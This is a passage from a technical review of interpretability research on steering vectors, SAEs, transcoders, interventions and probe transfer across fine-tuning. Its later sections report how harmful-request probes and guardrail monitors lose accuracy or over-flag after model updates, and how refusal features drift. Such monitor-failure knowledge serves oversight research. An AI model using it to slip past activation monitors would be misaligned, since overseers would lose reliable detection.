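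Comparing pushes requires a common scale, since the same steering strength may be small in one layer and large in another. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measures the change relative to the original activation:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after steering. A push of length 10 gives $\rho = 0.1$ if the activation has length 100 and $\rho = 0.5$ if it has length 20. In experiments that steered models from one language to another, many successful pushes were fairly small on this scale, while larger ones more often produced unstable or degenerate text. This is encouraging for surrogates, because it suggests that useful steering need not be extreme. But the experiments measured whether steering worked, and a surrogate might still fail to predict its other effects.

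A surrogate's score can also depend on how many variables are changed at once. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* tests a surrogate by replacing the value of each internal variable, with probability $p$, by its value on another input. A given pair of variables is replaced together in 1% of tests at $p = 0.1$ and in 25% at $p = 0.5$. A surrogate that ignores how two variables interact could therefore score well at $p = 0.1$ and badly at $p = 0.5$.

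Strength also matters when researchers use steering to confirm what a feature means, as they often do. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that at some strengths the output may not change as the feature's label suggests. For example, steering with a "coffee" feature might change nothing at strength 2, make the model mention coffee at 5, and produce nonsense at 10. A researcher who reports only the result at 5 has confirmed the label only at that strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that features can have different effects when steered even if they are active on similar texts and promote similar words.

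### Steering vectors on different inputs

A steering vector is a much simpler surrogate than a transcoder. To make one, researchers usually average the activations on examples of a behaviour and subtract the average on contrasting examples. They then add the vector to the activations on new inputs, implicitly predicting that it will push every input towards the behaviour. In 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues found that the same vector's effect varied greatly from input to input. Many vectors worked on new kinds of prompt, but those for several behaviours were sensitive to reasonable changes in wording.

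*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) made vectors from several prompt formats, using 250 examples for each combination of format and dataset, and tested them on 500 more. Vectors from every format increased the average logit difference in favour of the intended answer. But depending on the format, 29% to 43% of the test inputs moved in the opposite direction. On the six datasets that were hardest to steer, around half of the inputs did. An average can hide this. For example, if six inputs out of ten move by +3 and four by −1, the average is +1.4, and a researcher who reports only the average would conclude that the vector works.

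The training examples partly predict how well steering will work. Steering was stronger and more reliable when the activation differences between contrasting examples pointed in similar directions from pair to pair. Suppose one dataset has the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to the steering vector (1, 0), but in the second dataset that vector is 45 degrees away from each pair's difference.

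*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined how many examples are needed to find a stable steering direction. For each of 36 datasets, it compared vectors made from smaller samples with one made from 500 examples, repeating each comparison 25 times. The vectors became stable with fewer examples on datasets that were easier to steer. More examples would make the other vectors stable too, but even a precisely estimated average can represent individual inputs poorly.

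### Forecasting side effects

Steering one behaviour often changes others, and developers would like to know beforehand which ones. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that the size of a side effect depends mostly on the affected behaviour, so some behaviours are easily disturbed whatever the researcher steers. Whether the affected behaviour becomes stronger or weaker depends on its combination with the steered one and is harder to predict. The paper's forecasting method uses only the unsteered model to estimate how the effect of steering travels through the network and how later layers represent the affected behaviour.

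*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used simple statistics to predict how far the effects of steering an SAE feature would spread. These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly the feature is active. The evidence was strongest for GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, and weaker for Gemma 2 2B. But the researchers measured side effects through another SAE in a later layer, and that SAE may represent a steered network badly. Their main experiments also used only one steering strength.

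*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) predicts how strongly a researcher must steer a feature to get a fixed effect. Its predictors measure how crowded the SAE's dictionary is around the feature's direction, so they require only the SAE's weights. Their rank correlation with the required strength reached an absolute value of 0.546 for Gemma 2 models but only 0.266 for Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, the predictors identified which features would respond at all but could not rank the responsive ones by required strength. The predictors were also weaker in deep layers, where many features needed more steering than the experiment allowed.

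These forecasts are themselves reduced-form models. They describe which features have tended to respond to steering in particular networks, and the patterns vary enough that a developer would have to recheck them in each new network.

### Reconstruction error as a warning

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, tested whether an SAE's own error reveals when steering is unsafe. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with the names of possible classes. Their method encodes CLIP's vector for the image with an SAE, amplifies all the active features, and adds the resulting change to the original vector. Before a final step that restores the vector's original length, the result is

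$$x + \alpha(x - b) + \alpha(\hat{x} - x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction, $b$ is its bias and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The bias is close to the average image vector, so the second term moves the image away from the average and exaggerates what is distinctive about it. The third term is the SAE's error. Relative to the image's distance from the average, the error's length is the square root of the FVU.

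Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three image collections together and steered two versions of CLIP with it:

| Images | FVU | Relative length of error | Change in accuracy, smaller patches | Change in accuracy, larger patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.21 | 0.46 | +4.26 | +3.56 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (varied objects) | 0.44 | 0.66 | +2.75 | +3.09 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 1.93 | 1.39 | −5.84 | −2.95 |

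Changes are in percentage points. Patches are the squares into which CLIP divides an image. For the birds, the error was larger than the intended push, and steering reduced accuracy. The SAE's training data included bird photographs, so training on a collection does not guarantee a good fit to it.

They then added a gate that allows steering only if the SAE reconstructs the image well enough. They set the threshold so that 90% of the training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet passed, and tested the gate on six image collections that were not used to train the SAE. The next table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

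| Images | No steering | Steering all | Steering with gate | Share that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0% |
| Scenes | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.80 | 0.1% |
| Food | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.72 | 0% |
| Flowers | 63.70 | 64.11 | 63.70 | 0.1% |
| Varied objects (Caltech101) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.44 | 2.3% |
| Satellite photographs | 31.61 | 30.76 | 30.39 | 54.2% |

The gate prevented the two large losses, on aircraft and scenes. It also prevented small gains on food, flowers and objects, and it still allowed steering on more than half of the satellite photographs, where steering reduced accuracy. High error was therefore a useful but imperfect warning. Steering improved accuracy on all six collections when a separate SAE was trained on each, which supports the view that the poor fit caused the losses.

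With a perfect SAE, the formula's third term disappears and the method only moves each image away from the average, which doesn't require a dictionary. Good results on well-reconstructed images therefore don't confirm that individual features mean what their labels suggest. The experiment also measures whether steering helped classification, not whether the SAE predicted CLIP's new output.

### Training a surrogate under steering

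If surrogates fail under steering because they were fitted without it, an obvious response is to include steering in their training. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, do this with a method called Supervised Transcoder Replacement. They replace one MLP with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector $u$, which acts on 256 of the transcoder's features. The loss has three equally weighted parts:

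$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{A}^{\text{on}} + \mathcal{L}_{B}^{\text{on}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}$$

The first part rewards the target behaviour while steering is on. The second penalises any difference between the steered replacement's predictions and the unsteered original model's predictions on harmful requests. The third penalises differences between the two models when steering is off. After training, Yu and colleagues freeze the transcoder, discard $u$ and find new steering vectors with existing methods.

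The target behaviour was a preference for accepting correction or modification. The side effect they wanted to avoid was greater compliance with harmful requests, which they measured on 1,073 requests from three collections not used in training. The table shows the compliance rates for one method, which optimises the vector only for the target behaviour:

| Model | Original, unsteered | Replacement, unsteered | Original, steered | Replacement, steered |
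|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44% | 10.85% | 42.46% | 14.42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16% | 16.29% | 20.37% | 15.36% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92% | 11.09% | 34.97% | 12.91% |

The protection barely reduced the intended effect. On Gemma-3-4B, the average probability of the target answer was 79.6% with the replacement and 79.7% with the original, and on the other two models it was higher with the replacement. Some of that improvement did not come from steering. On Gemma-3-12B, the replacement alone raised the probability from 73.2% to 78.2%, so training had not kept the unsteered model entirely unchanged. The results also varied by method. On Llama, the replacement had no clear safety benefit for a method already designed to prevent side effects, and it slightly reduced that method's effect on the target behaviour.

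This looks promising as a way to control a model, but it makes the replacement worse at predicting the original model, because the second part of the loss trains the replacement to avoid the original's side effects. On Gemma-3-4B, the two models comply with harmful requests about equally often without steering. But a developer who used the replacement to estimate the effect of steering the original would expect a compliance rate of about 14%, when the actual rate is 42%. Each model has its own steering vector, though Yu and colleagues gave the two vectors the same nominal strength.

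To use the method, a developer must know which behaviours to protect, collect examples of them, train a transcoder for each model, and run the modified model in place of the original. Yu and colleagues do not report how much computing power the training requires. The protection carried over to unfamiliar harmful requests and to vectors found by different methods, but Yu and colleagues tested only one target behaviour and one steering strength, and all the vectors acted on the same 256 features. A replacement fitted to this intervention might not work for another behaviour or for much stronger steering.

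A surrogate meant for prediction would need a different second term, one that compares its output with the original's when both are steered. Its developers could then test it by using it to predict the effect of an intervention they had left out of the fitting, as David Wise did with his model of housing demand.

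## How steering and ablation change the network being studied

A surrogate can correctly predict the result of an intervention and still be wrong about how the network normally works. Steering and ablation may put the network in a state that no input would produce, and the later layers may then do something they never do otherwise. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how common such states are and when they matter. Here, activations are called natural if real inputs produce them and divergent if not. Some published experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15, but much weaker interventions can also produce divergent activations.

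### Swaps that leave the natural set

Suppose the natural activations for one class of input fill a disc with centre (5, 5) and radius 2. The points (7, 5) and (5, 7) are both on its edge. If we combine the first coordinate of (7, 5) with the second coordinate of (5, 7), we get (7, 7). Each coordinate value occurs in the natural activations, but the new point lies outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} = 2.83$ from the centre, or 1.41 times the radius.

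In general, let the two activations be $c+u$ and $c+v$, where $c$ is the centre. The swap gives $c + (u_1, v_2)$, which is outside the disc whenever $u_1^2 + v_2^2 > r^2$. If we pick both points at random from the disc, about one swap in ten ends up outside. Grant and colleagues also prove that the only convex sets that contain the result of every swap are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Swapping one coordinate at a time can produce any combination of values that occur separately, so the set must contain them all. A set in which two coordinates always rise and fall together is missing some of these combinations, so some swaps end up outside it.

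The theorem shows that some swap will leave the set, but not how far a typical intervention goes. Grant and colleagues therefore measured three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations under two conditions, as a steering vector does.
- SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's version of it.
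- Distributed alignment search, or DAS, looks for the part of an activation that stores a variable of some proposed algorithm. It learns new coordinates, swaps some of them between two inputs, and adjusts the coordinates until the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The network's weights stay fixed.

In the simplest case, DAS learns one direction $v$ of length 1, and the swap is

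$$\hat{h} = h_{\text{target}} + \big(v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{target}}\big)\,v$$

Grant and colleagues compared the changed activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. SAE reconstructions are never exact, so some divergence is unavoidable, even in the standard test of splicing a reconstruction into the network. Grant and colleagues stress that divergence alone does not make a method invalid.

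### When divergence matters

Divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. A layer that uses only the sum $h_1 + h_2$ gives the same result if we add 3 to $h_1$ and subtract 3 from $h_2$. If the later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing a 9 with a 2 changes nothing, even if 2 never occurs together with the network's other activations. But the first change would mislead someone who wanted to know how much $h_1$ and $h_2$ each contribute.

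Divergence is harmful if it gives the expected output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four activations, $h_1$ to $h_4$, that feed three units:

$$\text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5), \quad \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \quad \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

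| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference moves both B inputs into class A, as intended. But in the fifth row the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates. A researcher could mistake this result for confirmation of an account of how the network normally recognises class A, when the steered network used a different mechanism.

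Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears if they first move the changed activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. That point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its sum is indeed zero. However, this point is also the average of the two natural A activations, and the network does not put it in class A. An activation between natural ones is therefore not necessarily natural.

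A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. An extended version of the network has a third class, C, whose score is the value of unit 3 plus a context value, minus 1. After the intervention in the fifth row, unit 3 is 0.5 and the score for A is 0.25, so the network chooses C when the context value exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, it chooses C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested the intervention only at a context value of 0 would see the expected answer, A, and miss that the intervention changes the answer to C at a context value of 1. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, which is impossible in practice.

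### Training interventions to stay natural

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem with an extra training penalty, the counterfactual-latent loss. The proposed algorithm specifies which values its variables should have after a swap. The researchers find natural activations from inputs where the variables already have those values, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty is

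$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(\hat{h},\, h_{\text{CL}}\big)$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the activation after the swap. When they added a small multiple of this penalty to the usual DAS loss on a 7-billion-parameter model, divergence fell and interchange-intervention accuracy did not.

They also trained DAS on artificial activations with ten classes, using a version of the penalty that covers only the coordinates being swapped. Training on this penalty alone instead of the usual loss reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was 99.9% with the penalty and 99.7% with the usual loss. The penalty also improved accuracy when they trained the coordinates on four classes and tested them on four others. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. Those runs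 used three combinations of losses, so other differences between the losses may account for part of this relationship.

The method requires inputs with known values of the algorithm's variables. An average of natural activations can also be a poor target, as the point (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) shows. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that hidden pathways may exist even when there is less divergence, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

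### The subspace illusion

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had described a hidden pathway that DAS is likely to find. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and replace the activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units, with its value from $x = 5$. The hidden activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. We would see the same output if the direction carried the signal, even though the direction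 excludes the third unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small when it had to name the recipient of a gift. They used DAS to look for a direction that stores which of the two names comes first, then measured how much of the right name's lead in score over the wrong name a swap along that direction removes. If the swap removes more than 100% of the lead, the wrong name scores higher on average.

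| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 124% |
| Direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP vector slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. For the residual stream, the researchers defined the disconnected part as whatever three important later attention heads do not read. They also found an effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding one is weak evidence about what the MLP learned. They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components, and recommend running DAS on the residual stream instead.

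Peter Hase and colleagues found that a popular editing method can change what a model says about a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, even by editing layers that do not seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that these edits closely resemble swaps along a single direction, so they could also work by activating a dormant pathway. The edits are still useful for changing the model's answer, but their success does not show where the model stored the fact.

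Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry, and argue that good explanations also fail the test of removing the disconnected part. Their example is the third unit of the copying network. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has the connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that connected part raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

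This result depends on the vector's length. The formula for a swap assumes a direction of length 1, and after rescaling the connected part to that length, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but it removes it. Even so, the test does not work in this network:

| Direction | Full swap | Connected part only | Connected part rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
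| (0, 0, 1), which carries the signal | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), which does not | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the connected parts of the two directions differ only in length. The MLP in GPT-2 Small outputs 768 numbers rather than one, so the test can be more informative there.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed the network's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A drop in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that reliably removes half of the preference matters. The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, their directions changed the answer in 4% of cases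 for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

In the most recent paper, *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) shift the focus from the direction to the training objective. They prove that if we split an activation into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect on the output. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping the direction has an effect of 47% and swapping the whole activation has an effect of −8%, so swapping the rest should have an effect of about −55%.

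In the copying network, the cancelling effects appear only when a researcher separates the two directions. Swapping along (0.71, 0.71, 0) raises the dormant unit from 0 to 2, and swapping along (0.71, −0.71, 0) lowers it from 0 to −2. Swapping along both leaves it at 0, as on every natural input. It can therefore be misleading to interpret such effects as two real signals that normally cancel, a possibility that Makelov and colleagues considered and thought unlikely.

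DAS tends to find such directions because its usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On a sentiment task, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS directions just before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of swapping the whole vector, depending on the model. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input. They conclude that a larger effect alone is not stronger evidence and recommend comparing every learned direction with a whole-vector swap. By that standard, even the successful residual-stream direction has some excess, with an effect of 141% against 124% for the whole-vector swap.

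### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, and measured how much each later layer added to the answer's logit. After the replacement, a later attention layer often added more to the logit, and later MLPs, which normally reduce it, reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

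The two kinds of compensation can look the same from outside. In this invented example, each restores 70% of a loss of 2:

| | Ablated layer | Later layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, before ablation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Backup, after ablation | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Suppression, before ablation | 2 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| Suppression, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total falls by 0.6 in both cases, but only the backup layer makes up for any of the lost contribution. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the later layer's contribution as well as the output.

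Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and ablating a useful head sometimes improved the prediction. Compensation was much more regular on the factual prompts, where a linear fit to one layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

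Possibly 30% of the self-repair needs no response from any later head or MLP. It comes from the division by vector size that precedes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the final vector smaller, so the division increases everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and no later component changes, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

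With a logit of 10, a direct contribution of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the contribution changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets 38% of the loss. In one head that Rushing and Nanda examined on the tokens where it contributed most, setting the output to zero always reduced the divisor, while replacing it with the head's output on other text did so about 91% of the time.

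Self-repair resembles the behaviour in Lucas's argument, since the rest of the system responds to an intervention and offsets part of it. But while the network's weights stay fixed, the way it responds doesn't change, so a surrogate that included the compensation could predict it. The local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* can't fully do this, because it freezes the attention patterns and the divisor. Lucas's argument would apply if a developer trained the network further with the head missing, since training could change how the network responds.

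Fixed redundancy covers only some cases of self-repair. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats self-repair as overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient. This describes a backup head, but not an MLP that suppresses less when there is less to suppress, or a division that rescales whatever is left.

Training might have prepared the network to compensate for lost components. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of the network during training and that some researchers had suspected as the cause. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can compensate. Rushing and Nanda offer preliminary evidence for another explanation, that each layer refines the current prediction, so later layers correct more when earlier ones have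 done less.

### Interventions as the final test

The strength of the evidence from a successful intervention depends on what the surrogate is for. If a developer plans to steer a network, the surrogate needs to be accurate about the steered state, so a correct prediction about that state is direct evidence of its faithfulness, even if no input could produce the state. If the surrogate is meant to explain normal operation, the same result is weaker evidence, because the network may have reached the predicted output through a pathway it does not normally use.

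Researchers can't solve this by allowing only natural states. In the earlier network $y = 3a - b$, $a$ and $b$ are normally equal, so the wrong surrogates $2a$ and $2b$ normally give the right output. Exposing them takes an unnatural intervention such as ablating $b$, which a penalty for divergence would discourage. The ablation correctly shows how the output depends on $b$, and it would mislead only someone who concluded that $b$ normally varies separately from $a$.

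A claim about normal operation therefore also needs evidence from ordinary runs. In the copying network, recording the dormant unit on a few ordinary inputs would show that it is always zero and so cannot be carrying the signal. In a larger network, researchers can check whether an intervention activates units that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and repeat the intervention in other contexts. Null results need a similar check. If a surrogate predicts that a head matters but ablating the head barely changes the output, the surrogate may still be right about the head, and its only error may be leaving out how other parts of the network compensate for the loss.

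## Surrogates before and after fine-tuning

Unlike steering and ablation, fine-tuning changes a network's weights. Developers train a base language model to continue text, and before release they nearly always fine-tune it to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason at length. Fitting new surrogates after every round of fine-tuning takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply the old ones to the fine-tuned network.

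The basic test of this practice compares three fidelity scores: the original surrogate's score on the base model, its score on the tuned model, and the score of a new surrogate fitted to the tuned model. The new surrogate is needed because tuning may have made the property easier or harder to read. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe that reads which attribute a prompt has assigned to an entity. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the original probe's accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but a refitted probe reached only 0.792. On these figures, only 0.078 of the 0.150 loss comes from using an old probe. Tuning can also make a property easier to read. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), newly fitted probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3 models after post-training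 than before it, so an old probe whose accuracy stayed constant would have been less accurate than a new one.

### Base dictionaries on chat models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, ran an early version of this test on a middle layer of three small models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, quotes their main result for Mistral-7B. When spliced into the chat model, the base SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss, and an SAE trained on the chat model recovered 99.01%. These scores are close partly because they are measured against the large effect of zeroing the layer, which raised the chat model's cross-entropy from 1.70 to 10.37. The base SAE raised it by about 0.100 and the chat SAE by about 0.086, so the base SAE's increase was about 16% larger. The base SAE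 also used more active features.

Transfer failed in two cases. The first was on unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly at the marker that opens a text and at line breaks. The SAEs reconstructed them so badly in the other model that the errors spread through later layers, and Kissane and colleagues excluded these activations from the figures above. For Mistral, they solved the problem by training the base SAE on 5 million more tokens from the chat model, which made it about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The second case was Gemma v1 2B, where the base SAE did not work on the chat model at all. The weights of its base and chat versions differ by an unusually large amount.

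A surrogate can also transfer well because it was already mediocre on the base model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) spliced SAEs fitted to the base version of Gemma 2 2B into both the base and chat versions. The SAEs increased cross-entropy on web text by 0.8631 for the base model and 0.8860 for the chat model. The second increase is only 3% larger, but a rise of 0.86 more than halves the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token.

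These studies changed the model and mostly kept the text the same. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) changed the text and the model separately, using six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and their chat versions. When the base models read chat conversations instead of web text, the FVU of their SAEs rose by about 5%. Replacing the base models with the chat models raised it by another 2% to 3%, so the unfamiliar text did more harm than the new weights. Overall, the base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models, and the true gap may be larger because the chat SAEs had only a quarter as much training data. The SAEs for the two Qwen2.5 models hardly degraded, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

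### Old features with new uses

An SAE's feature labels may no longer be right even when its reconstruction is good. Galichin and colleagues looked at the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most. The SAEs still captured much of the change there, but of the features active in either model, only 10% to 50% were active in both. Each code has 100 active features, so about 18 to 67 were shared. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that the dictionary stays useful while its features become active in new situations.

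Refusal shows why this matters. Using one dictionary for both versions of Gemma 2 2B, the researchers picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the base model, and the 64 that did so in the chat model. Only 5 features were on both lists. They then combined each list into a direction resembling the one that controls refusal, and tested both directions on the chat model:

| Features chosen using | Cosine similarity to refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
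|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |

Someone who had labelled the features on the base model would therefore have missed most of those that control refusal in the chat model. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the chat model's activations came from the end of its chat template and the base model's from a line break in plain text. The similarity of 0.51 also leaves about 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, so this result doesn't rule out that tuning also created something new.

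### Probes that rank correctly and flag too much

The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a distilled model trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the change in AUC and, in brackets, how far the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had rotated.

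| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (35°) | −0.006 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35°) | +0.017 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31°) | +0.027 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (31°) | +0.006 (17°) |

A large rotation can be harmless because a probe responds only to movement along its own direction. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two activations, and the average activations are (0, 0) for safe prompts and (2, 0) for unsafe prompts. If tuning moves the unsafe average to (2, 1.2), the direction from the safe average to the unsafe one rotates by 31 degrees, but the probe's average scores do not change.

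The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so it can miss another kind of failure. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes at their default threshold flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68%. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. In the worst of 18 comparisons, from the base to the chat version of Mistral-7B, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC fell by only 0.0058, and it changed no more than that in any other comparison.

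If harmless prompts' scores follow a bell curve, moving them all up by 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. If harmful prompts' scores move up by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. The opposite also happened between two versions of Mistral's chat model, where the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37% while the AUC barely moved. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten were among the nine comparisons that started from a base model, but those nine also differed from the rest in prompt format, so the type of update may not be the reason.

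When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 harmless prompts scored by the new model, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting it requires no new labels, but someone has to know that the model has changed.

Sometimes the ranking fails too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the tuning used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small additions to them. In 43% of the LoRA cases, the old probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05.

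This result seems to contradict the other two studies, since LoRA is usually a lighter change than turning a base model into a chat model. The choice of layer may explain much of the disagreement. Tsatsos and Shire and Kim report results mainly for layers chosen because probes work well there, while Duan averages over six fixed layers and finds that the failures are concentrated in particular combinations of property and layer. Duan also reads only the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the model answers, where tuning may have its greatest effect.

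After fine-tuning, the network usually still contains the information the probes need. Probes retrained on the tuned models recovered most of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUC, which was the criterion for success. Such a map can still leave the probe's threshold wrong. In Shire and Kim's tests, one way of fitting it left the false-alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and another did so in 13 of them.

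### Steering vectors

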